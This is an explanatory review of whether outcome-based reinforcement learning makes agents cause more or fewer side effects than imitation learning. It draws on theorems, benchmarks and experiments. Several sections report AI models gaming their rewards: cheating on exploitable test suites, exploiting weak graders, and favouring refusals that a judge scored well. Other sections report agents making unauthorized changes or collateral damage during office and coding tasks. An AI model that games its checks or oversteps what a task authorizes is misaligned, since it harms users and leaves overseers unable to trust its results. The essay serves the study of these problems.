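# Whether outcome-based reinforcement learning reduces or increases side effects

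## What the question asks and how side effects are measured

In research on AI agents, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that the task does not require and the reward does not score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list in advance everything a robot might damage.

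A robot could also learn the job by copying people, who mostly walk around vases. The question is whether training on results makes an agent more or less careful than training on demonstrations. Amodei and colleagues give a reason to expect less care, which is that a reward covering only one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the rest, so the agent may cause a large disruption for a tiny advantage. A theorem about incomplete rewards makes part of this argument precise. But an indifferent agent has no reason to seek out the vase either, so how often it breaks one depends on how it behaved before training and on whether breaking things helps it earn reward.

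### How the two kinds of training work

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action. In practice, it is a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action. A language model's actions are pieces of text, some of which operate tools such as a file editor or an email program. The base model is the model before the training under study, and a rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

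In outcome-based reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, receives a score based only on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat attempts that scored well. For tool-using agents, the scorer is often a program. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a verifier checks the final state of the environment, or the full record of the attempt, against the instruction and returns one number. If the task is to move a box across a room, a verifier that checks only the box's final position returns the same number whether or not the agent broke a vase along the way.

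Imitation learning trains an agent to reproduce demonstrated behavior. For language models, this is called supervised fine-tuning. The training data specify every step, including steps that no scorer would have checked.

The predominant algorithm in recent reinforcement learning for agents, according to *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The agent makes several attempts at the same task. The algorithm scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage, which is positive for better-than-average attempts and negative for the others. The update then raises the probability of the former and lowers that of the latter. Leaving out some refinements that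 keep each step small, the change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q), \qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $q$ is the task, $G$ the number of attempts, $o_i$ the $i$-th attempt, $r_i$ its reward, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ the direction in parameter space that makes that attempt more likely.

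Suppose the robot makes sixteen attempts, the number DeepSeek-AI used per question in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and four of them deliver the box. With a reward of 1 for delivery and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If two of the four successes broke the vase, they still get about 1.73. GRPO also gives every step of an attempt the same credit, as *FIPO* (2026) points out, so the update strengthens the swing that hit the vase as much as the motion that set the box down. If all sixteen attempts deliver the box, the group produces no training signal, even if some of them broke the vase. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) notes this for a variant that compares each attempt with the average of the others.

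*DeepSeekMath* shows that the same kind of formula covers supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation, if demonstrations replace the agent's own attempts and every coefficient is set to 1. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) explain the two differences from imitation. This kind of reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the agent trains on its own attempts rather than someone else's recorded behavior. It also pushes probability away from bad attempts, which plain imitation never does.

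Either kind of training moves the policy away from the base model. Researchers measure how far with KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution over actions has moved from another. For a base policy $\pi_0$ and a trained policy $\pi$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \pi_0(a)\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

If the base model goes around the vase half the time and straight through it half the time, the KL divergence is about 0.51 whether the trained robot goes through the vase nine times in ten or around it nine times in ten. KL divergence measures how much behavior changed, not whether the agent became more careful. (Swapping the two policies in the formula gives about 0.37, which is why papers state the direction they use.) It is also an imperfect predictor of lost skills. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between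 divergence from the starting model and the drop in performance on tasks outside the training.

Many training objectives include a penalty for KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model that training started from. If that model avoids breaking vases, the penalty may be the only term in the objective that discourages breaking them. Its strength varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. DeepSeek-AI used 0.001 for its model R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the pull toward the original model weakened during training. Shenfeld and colleagues used no explicit penalty.

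### What demonstrations carry

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving to explain why one might learn from an expert. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays off the curb and far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down how to weigh these things against each other. A recording of good driving reflects that weighting even if nobody has written it down. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) similarly argues that constraints such as avoiding obstacles on the way to a goal can be very hard to encode in a reward. Both papers infer a reward or a set of constraints instead of simply copying actions, but the information still comes from the demonstrations. In the box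 example, the training data includes people's detours around the vase even though nobody has defined a vase.

Imitation also copies carelessness. Abbeel and Ng assume an expert who tries to do well "without necessarily succeeding", and they guarantee performance close to the expert's. If the people in the recordings scrape the door frame on every tenth trip, a perfect imitator will scrape it about as often. DeepSeek-AI raised a related complaint, that human-written reasoning introduces cognitive biases and caps performance at the level of the examples.

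Demonstrations also cover only what the demonstrators encountered, so recordings from rooms without vases teach little about vases. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe the equivalent limit for text: supervised training improves a quality such as safety only to the extent that the data represent it, and models trained purely to predict demonstrations may still give untruthful or unsafe answers. Any finding that imitation is more or less careful than reinforcement learning therefore depends partly on the particular demonstrators.

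### Neighboring problems

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns its reward by covering a mess with material it cannot see through. If the same robot cleans the floor properly but knocks over a vase on the way, that is a side effect. A better check for messes would detect the covered mess but would not protect the vase, because the floor really is clean. An agent can cause side effects while completing its task as intended, so a study that counts only reward hacking will miss them.

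Changes in an agent's own style are a separate matter. DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero, which was trained without demonstrations of how to reason, sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) explains why this can happen under outcome reward. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on every word of the demonstrated reasoning, which ties it to a fixed body of text. A reward for the final answer does not constrain the wording of the reasoning that leads to it. The paper's proof puts a finite limit on drift under supervised fine-tuning and none under outcome reward. The proof concerns how much drift each kind of training permits, so the amount that occurs in a practical run has to be measured.

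Style and side effects are both kinds of unrewarded behavior, meaning any feature of how an agent acts that the reward does not score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that training can amplify or suppress such features. Evidence about style therefore helps to establish that training changes unscored behavior, and perhaps why. It is weak evidence about damage, because a change in style, such as reasoning in two languages, does no damage by itself.

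Unnecessary code edits are a borderline case. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a bug that a one-line change would have fixed. The model deleted five lines and inserted sixty, and the result passed the same five tests. This report counts the extra code as an effect on the world, though it might look like a matter of taste, because it stays in someone's program and someone has to review it.

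### Scores the agent never sees

Measuring side effects requires a hidden score, a safety measure that the experimenter records but never uses for training. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small simulated worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden score called the "performance function". If a designer uses such a score in training, for instance as an impact penalty on changes to the environment, it becomes part of the reward.

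Choosing what to compare the agent against in the hidden score is harder. One recurring method, which Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues describe in *Negative side effects*, is to estimate how the world would have looked if the agent had been absent or had acted differently. Zhu and colleagues avoid this estimate by planting bugs in working programs, so that they know the smallest repair. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, lists the changes that each user request authorizes and counts every other change as collateral damage. This count is exact, but it measures unauthorized changes rather than harm, and some unauthorized changes, such as a comment on a ticket, may do no harm.

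*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) also distinguishes damage that an agent could avoid while still doing its task from damage that it could not. Its example is a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. Even avoidable damage may be worth accepting. The owner may prefer some dirt on the rug if going around it takes ten times as long.

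### Three comparisons

The most direct test trains two copies of one base model, one by reinforcement learning and one by imitation, and compares them. Shenfeld and colleagues did this with a language model of three billion parameters, using the same prompts for both methods and dozens of training settings. They measured lost skills rather than side effects, but the same design could be used for both. The comparison can still mislead, because the two methods differ in more than the source of their data. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, note that the training objective, the density of the feedback and the optimization procedure usually change too. In their experiments, which trained small models to match larger ones, the learning rate (the size of each training step) mattered far more than the source of the training text. Average scores on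 unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 percentage points at the lower rate but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 at the higher one. A poorly chosen learning rate could therefore make imitation look more destructive than it is.

Testing a model before and after reinforcement learning is simpler and needs no demonstrations. It can show that a particular run changed the model's behavior. It cannot show that imitation would have done better, or that further training of any other kind would not have had the same effect. This design is easy to mistake for the direct test, because reinforcement learning so often starts from a model that has already been through imitation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) has a good example, about caution in general and not side effects in particular. An agent that handled requests for medication refills had the following scores:

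| Stage | Score on high-risk requests | Score on all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.151 | 0.386 |
| After imitation | 0.195 | 0.318 |
| After imitation, then GRPO | 0.032 | 0.431 |

The GRPO run began from the imitation-trained model, so the last two rows show the effect of adding reinforcement learning after imitation, not a contest between the two methods. Reinforcement learning undid a cautious habit, reducing the average number of questions the agent asked from 2.8 to 1.3. The agent improved on all requests taken together because the imitation-trained version had been investigating harmless cases too much.

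Comparing finished products is the easiest method, but it provides the least evidence about training. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, GPT-5.4 reached the user's goal in 88.1% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, yet they caused collateral damage in 7.5% and 23.9% of runs. This 16.4-point gap is good evidence that models with nearly equal success can differ in how carefully they act, which matters to anyone choosing a product. But the two models come from different companies and differ in both data and training. Even within one company, the effects of training methods can be hard to separate. The DeepSeek-R1 pipeline alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning, using each twice, so the effect of either method can't be determined from the finished model alone.

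### Why success must be equal

In the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, an agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each time step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. In the world built to test side effects, the hidden score includes these points and subtracts another 5 or 10 if the agent leaves a box somewhere it is hard to move back from. An agent that stands still does no damage but finishes with −100, far below one that reaches the goal and jams the box into a corner. Leike and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that the hidden score would reflect the task as well as safety. A rise in such a combined score could come from more success or from less damage, so a study of side effects needs to report the two separately.

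A study of side effects also needs to compare damage among agents that succeed equally often, or among successful attempts only. Zhu and colleagues measure edit size only for repairs that pass the tests. Otherwise, a weak model that returned the buggy program unchanged would appear to do the least damage. The comparison can still be unfair, because a weak model's few successes may come mostly from easy bugs. When Zhu and colleagues compare versions of a model with and without extended reasoning, they mostly avoid this problem by using only the problems that both versions solved.

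The rule matters especially here because reinforcement learning usually raises success, and greater competence can either reduce or increase damage. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues distinguish clumsy agents, which break whatever is around them, from very proficient ones, which may use up every resource and disrupt anyone in their way. A robot that learns to steer will hit fewer vases even if it gives no more weight to avoiding damage, while one that used to get stuck at the door will hit more because it now gets into the room.

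The definition of success can change the measured rate of side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that 12.8% of successful runs caused collateral damage. But 45 of its 201 tasks are deliberately ambiguous, so that the right move is to ask the user a question. The benchmark has no goal to check on those tasks and counts every run as a success. Without them, the figure is 4.1%.

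## Why optimizing an incomplete reward could make side effects worse

The main theoretical argument against outcome-based reinforcement learning is that rewarded and unrewarded goals compete for limited resources. For example, any time a robot spends avoiding the furniture slows its delivery of boxes. If the reward counts only speed, a strong enough optimizer will eventually spend no time avoiding the furniture.

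### The incomplete-reward theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. A state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a shared budget. Each attribute $i$ has a floor $b_i$, below which it cannot fall. The robot's reward rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually maximizes its reward. The model doesn't specify the robot's learning algorithm.

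The first result is that if this process settles at some state $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k=b_k \quad\text{for every attribute } k \text{ that the reward leaves out.}$$

To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor when the process finished. The robot could then score higher by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed budget to raise one that the reward includes, so the process would not have finished.

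Suppose the true value is $\sqrt{\text{speed}}+\sqrt{\text{care}}$, but the reward counts only speed. Speed and care cannot be negative, and together they can use at most 10 units.

| Stage | Speed | Care | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 3.65 |
| Slack used up | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Further optimization | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Full optimization | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At the start, three units of the budget are idle. Using them for speed takes nothing from care, so the true value rises. After that, every extra unit of speed comes out of care. The true value falls slowly at first and drops below its starting level only when speed passes about 9.7. The person therefore remains better off than at the start for most of the time that care is falling, which is another reason to report success and damage separately.

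The theorem covers only the end point of optimization, so it does not guarantee the helpful early phase. At the start, the robot could give up all five units of care for a tiny gain in speed and still increase its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out by assuming that the robot gives up only as much of an omitted attribute as it must to gain reward. They then prove that small gains in reward near the starting point also raise true value, provided the reward includes the attributes that add the most value for the person per unit of budget at that point.

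A second theorem gives a stronger result, that the eventual loss can be as large as you like, under two further conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The second condition fails in the example, because care stops at zero and true value never goes below 3.16. It also fails for a single vase, which can break only once. Full optimization can also be a net gain even when care falls to zero. If the robot had started with speed 0 and care 5, for a true value of 2.24, full optimization would still have left the person better off.

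Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the harmful case with a content recommender that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The reward counts only the first two. As the recommender optimizes this reward, total utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes the reward counts.

Their robot has no concern at all for what the reward omits, which is a harsh assumption for a model that has already learned a good deal from people. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, relax it, using an economic theory of employees whose bosses can measure only part of the job. Their agent divides limited effort among several qualities and gives quality $i$ the weight

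$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation scores it}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is how much the person values the quality, $r_i$ is how much the evaluation rewards it, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behavior. They prove that unscored qualities never get more effort than the person would want and usually get less. With $\lambda=0.5$ and all other weights equal to 1, the agent in the worked example settles at speed 8 and care 2. It keeps some of its care, but less than the 5 that would be best for the person.

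Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that someone would have to check, and ten tools form 45 pairs, so the number of things that can go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Evaluation budgets rarely grow that fast, which is a good reason to expect rewards to cover a smaller share of behavior as agents gain tools. The further claim that damage grows without limit is less secure, because their theorem shows that unscored qualities get too little effort but doesn't show that the shortfall increases as coverage falls. They suggest testing this directly by giving one base model tool sets of different sizes and measuring the unscored qualities.

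### Why arbitrary changes tend to be bad

Both models concern things that compete with the reward for resources, but most things in a room do not. When a robot is moving a box, a picture on the wall uses nothing the robot needs. One might expect an agent that is indifferent to such things to improve them about as often as it makes them worse.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that people have usually been living or working in the places where robots operate, and have already arranged them to suit themselves. A random change is therefore more likely to spoil that arrangement than to improve it. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes chores as the few ways in which we want our houses to be different, while most other changes would be undesirable. *Learning what to do by simulating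 the past* (AIhub, 2021) gives the example of walking into a room that contains an elaborate house of cards. Even if you have never seen one like it, you know not to knock it down, because somebody clearly put effort into building it.

Shah and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. It considers what the previous occupant of a room, Alice, might have cared about, and picks the preferences that make the room's present state most probable:

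$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\,\ln p(s_0\mid\theta),$$

where $s_0$ is the state in which the robot finds the room and $\theta$ stands for Alice's preferences. If Alice has been walking around a room and its vase is still intact, she was probably avoiding the vase. In a small simulated room, an agent that planned with the stated reward alone walked straight through the vase, and one that added the inferred preferences went around it.

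The same experiments also show where the idea stops working. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, its survival was almost no evidence of her wishes, and the agent broke it. The present state is good evidence of people's wishes only for things they had a real chance to disturb. Some changes are also desirable. In another room, a toy train needed a fresh battery to keep running. Two rival methods that penalize change in general also penalized using the battery, so they did not keep the train running when the reward left that out. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, also note that side effects can be neutral or positive. They divide a reward into a task part and an environment part, and consider the second more prone to error because it has to cover everything that could happen outside the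 task.

This argument applies to any agent that makes many arbitrary changes, including a clumsy one trained by imitation. It counts against reinforcement learning in particular only if there is reason to think that reward training produces more such changes.

### Many ways to earn the same reward

A reward for the box's final position doesn't specify how the robot should move the box there. The robot can carry it, drag it or throw it. In a simulator with faulty physics, the robot might shake the box until the box shoots across the room. Training on demonstrations rules out nearly all of these methods, at least in familiar situations. So when training on a sparse reward (one that arrives rarely, typically only at the end of a task) succeeds, there is less reason to expect a solution that a person would recognize. An unfamiliar solution is more likely to disturb something that people had arranged.

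Training can reach far fewer solutions than the reward permits. An agent that acts at random will almost never complete a long task, and if every attempt fails, GRPO provides no learning signal. Developers therefore start from a model that already behaves sensibly or add rewards for intermediate steps, and either choice steers the search toward a small part of the space. This is a strong argument against the idea that reinforcement learning picks a solution at random, but a weaker one against the more modest worry that some systems get enough guidance to learn and can still find solutions their developers didn't expect. One example is MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. Nobody could predict its chess strategies by reading its source code.

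Another reply is that the name of the training method matters less than how much freedom it gives the model. Rewarding a model at every step for matching a demonstration amounts to imitation. Conversely, a model that learns to imitate a reward-trained agent will pick up that agent's unwanted behavior along with its skills.

A developer who uses less reinforcement learning may need a more intelligent base model to get the same work done, and that model may be riskier in other ways. Any useful agent also has to learn some of what reinforcement learning teaches, such as a sense of its own abilities. The relevant comparison is therefore between equally useful agents. These replies don't settle how much damage either method causes, but they are reasons to focus on how tightly the reward and the starting model constrain reinforcement learning, rather than on whether developers use it.

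### Whether more capable agents do worse

If optimization eventually harms whatever the reward omits, stronger optimizers should do more harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the best-known early test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine faulty rewards in simulations of highway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks got a lower true reward. With four of them the drop was abrupt, which Pan and colleagues called a phase transition.

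In one traffic task, the true aim was to keep commutes short, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Above a certain size, the networks instead stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the average commute got longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

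Two of the other tasks are closer to the theorem because their rewards left something out entirely. The pandemic reward omitted political cost, and the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see a reason for them. The insulin reward counted health risk but not expense, and the larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall. The type of fault also seems to matter. Results got worse in one of the four cases where the reward included everything relevant but gave something too little weight, and in four of the five where it measured the wrong thing or covered only part of the road network. This is consistent with even a small weight giving an attribute some protection, though nine cases are not many.

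The game Riverraid was an exception. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Both rewards rose with network size because larger networks flew better, surviving longer and scoring more points by passing checkpoints.

These experiments support the claim that optimizing a faulty reward more strongly can lead to worse outcomes, but much of their evidence concerns reward hacking rather than side effects, and they included no imitation-trained agents for comparison.

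Later work on language models has not confirmed the trend with size. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decide whether to answer questions about images or refuse them. The share of answers that a judge model classed as reward hacking fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion. Even so, the judge rated 54.9% of the largest model's answers worse than those of the supervised baseline from which reinforcement learning started. The reward scored the form of the answer and favored refusal instead of checking the result. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploitation of a weak grader rose by about 25 percentage points during training, whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

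Among finished coding agents, the trend is the opposite. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents did on tests they could see and on hidden tests that combined the same features. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two. The gap is an imperfect measure of cheating, though, because a weak agent can also have one if it tries honestly but fails to make the features work together. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not infer any general effect of size from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in training, prompting and tasks. Wang and Huang conjecture, without proof, that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself.

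The idea that training helps before it harms has held up better. In one of their Riverraid tasks, Pan and colleagues found that longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model trained to write programs against an exploitable set of tests. The model's score on those tests rose to 0.86, while its score on a complete set peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

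Such collapses now seem to come with more warning than Pan and colleagues feared. Beigi and colleagues had their model assess fixed sample solutions at intervals, and its assessments reflected the gap between the tests and the task about 40 steps before sustained cheating began. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and predicted, before training a larger one, when cheating would reach half of all its attempts. The typical error was 11.3%. The timing depended on the learning rate, the number of attempts per task and the order of the tasks, as well as on how often the model cheated at the start. Choosing a better order nearly doubled the length of training before cheating took over. Both methods require experimenters to know which exploit to look for, so they would not warn of a side effect that nobody has thought of.

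### When the argument fails

The theorem assumes that care uses up something the reward needs. If it doesn't, the robot in the worked example can raise its speed to 10 and keep its care at 5, for a true value of 5.40, the best result so far. This case may be common. With a verifier that checks only delivery, a detour around the vase doesn't reduce the reward as long as the box still arrives. The detour does reduce the expected reward if the designer penalizes each step or sets a tight time limit, or if a longer route gives the robot more chances to fail. Two developers could therefore use the same verifier and get different amounts of damage because one of them also penalized slow work.

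Carelessness can also lower the reward, since a robot that hits furniture may drop the box. Suppose that speed in the example can never exceed twice the level of care. The robot can then reach a speed of at most about 6.7, with care at 3.3 and a true value of 4.41. Wang and Huang describe this as unscored qualities free-riding on scored ones. This link reduces the neglect of care but doesn't remove it, since care still ends up below 5. The amount of protection depends on how closely the scored and unscored qualities are linked in a particular task. Colliding with a heavy table will probably ruin a delivery, but brushing a vase off a shelf may not affect it.

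Finally, training may stop before the harmful phase. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule for stopping early in small simulated environments. The rule prevented the harm in every case but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the faulty reward was close to the true one. Stopping at the best moment is harder, because the reward is still rising when the true value starts to fall, and only someone tracking a hidden score would notice. But real training runs end, and many also keep the agent close to its base model, so an agent may never get near the extreme allocation that the theorem describes.

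## Why reinforcement learning could leave fewer side effects than imitation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes the end result of optimization, whatever the algorithm. How an agent learns also matters, and reinforcement learning may have some advantages over imitation. A reward-trained agent practices recovering from its own mistakes, may finish a task in fewer steps, and tends to stay close to its base model. Any of these could reduce damage that the reward does not measure.

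### Compounding error

A robot that learns only from recordings of people crossing a room learns what to do in the places where people walked. If it drifts off course and gets wedged between a shelf and a table, no recording covers that position, so its next action is more likely to be wrong. Another wrong action takes it further from the recorded positions, and it may then damage things that the demonstrators never came near.

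Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $\epsilon$ the probability that the imitator departs from the expert's action in situations the expert encounters. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. For plain imitation of an expert $\pi^*$,

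$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon.$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra cost can be of order 10. It can grow with the square of $T$ because a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ later ones. This is a worst case, but some problems come within a factor of about two of it. In a sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite, the same error rate and number of steps give about 4.7 expected mistakes.

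The bound improves if the agent has learned to act well in the situations that its own actions produce. If its error rate there is $\epsilon$, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When $u=1$, the extra cost is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. When nobody can undo a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound goes back to 10. Breaking a vase early on is a mistake of this kind if the cost counts every step for which the vase lies broken.

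Outcome-based reinforcement learning is on-policy, so it gives an agent practice in situations like the gap between the shelf and the table. But the better bound requires on-policy data and an expert, not a reward, and Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), doesn't use a reward. The robot tries to cross the room, an expert labels each situation it encountered with the right action, and the robot trains on all the labels collected so far before trying again.

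An expert would steer the wedged robot out without hitting the shelf, but a reward for delivery is the same whether or not the shelf falls. Both of Ross and colleagues' bounds compare the agent with an expert, so they hold for any cost in the stated range, including a damage score that nobody used in training. Outcome reward doesn't provide this comparison, and it corrects only the slips that threaten the delivery.

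Theorists also disagree about how serious compounding is. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst case, the quadratic growth remains even if the learner can query the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain imitation can often avoid it when trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a model more the less probability it gave to the demonstrated action. If the expert is deterministic, and the learner can represent the expert's policy and applies the same rule at every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Without further assumptions, querying the expert cannot improve on this. In the paper's tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow with the length of the task.

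The problem is harder for robots because their actions are continuous quantities such as forces and angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look benign. The proof also covers reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recordings, so using a reward does not help unless the robot can also interact with the world. Several remedies need no reward, including more expressive policies, more varied demonstrations, and committing to several actions at a time, which *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies.

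Language-model agents' mistakes often seem recoverable. He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PivotOPD*, traced failed attempts back to an early mistake and found that guiding the model for a few turns afterwards could make the attempt succeed. Training on corrections from a stronger model also competes well with training on reward. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) has the student model begin a task and an expert model finish it, so the student sees how to continue from situations it reached itself. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes student and expert actions within an attempt. This beat both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on software engineering tasks, with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

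Reward training may also help less in unfamiliar situations than the theory suggests. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) trained models on one dataset of tool calls and tested them on others. GRPO had the best score in 29 of 54 tests and supervised fine-tuning in 19, but GRPO's average lead was under one percentage point. The reward measured agreement with reference calls, so the experiment doesn't test the incomplete rewards that raise concern about side effects. None of these agent studies measured damage. They support on-policy training, which a developer who wants careful behavior could do with a careful teacher.

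### Shorter routes

An agent can also cause less damage by taking fewer steps. Suppose a delivery robot has a 0.5% chance of causing incidental damage at each step. A robot that imitates a meandering 200-step route causes an average of 1.0 incidents per delivery, while a reward-trained robot that has found an 80-step route causes 0.4. If incidents are independent, the chance of at least one per delivery falls from 63% to 33%.

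Even without a step penalty or a time limit, a reward for delivery can favor the shorter route. If each step carries a 0.5% chance of permanently losing the box, the 200-step route succeeds 37% of the time and the 80-step route 67%.

The route that is 2.5 times shorter causes less damage only if its steps are less than 2.5 times as dangerous. If haste raises the damage rate to 1.25% per step, the 80-step route also causes 1.0 incidents. This condition could easily fail, because people often take a longer route to avoid something fragile, and the steps that training removes may be the careful ones. The clinical agent that handled medication refills asked fewer questions after GRPO, and its score on high-risk requests fell. Collision counts from robot experiments are better evidence of which effect is larger than this arithmetic is.

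If both robots do damage at the same rate per step, they do the same damage per hour of operation. Total damage therefore does not fall if the owner uses the saved time for more deliveries.

### Staying close to the base model

Reinforcement learning may also preserve more of what the base model already knows. A model trained on a great deal of human behavior has probably learned to walk around vases, and further training can unintentionally erase that habit. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning erases less than imitation does. Many policies can solve a new task, and on-policy training tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the base model. Imitation moves the model toward the demonstrations, even if they are far from what the base model would do.

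Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen 2.5, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. For imitation, the mathematics and chemistry demonstrations came from larger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They then tested each trained model on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, truthfulness and programming. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the old ones nearly unchanged. Imitation reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old skills, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter robot model that learned to pick up a can in simulation and was then tested on opening and closing drawers.

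Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal representations less than imitation did. On a scale where 1 means that a trained model relates texts to one another just as its base model does, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after imitation.

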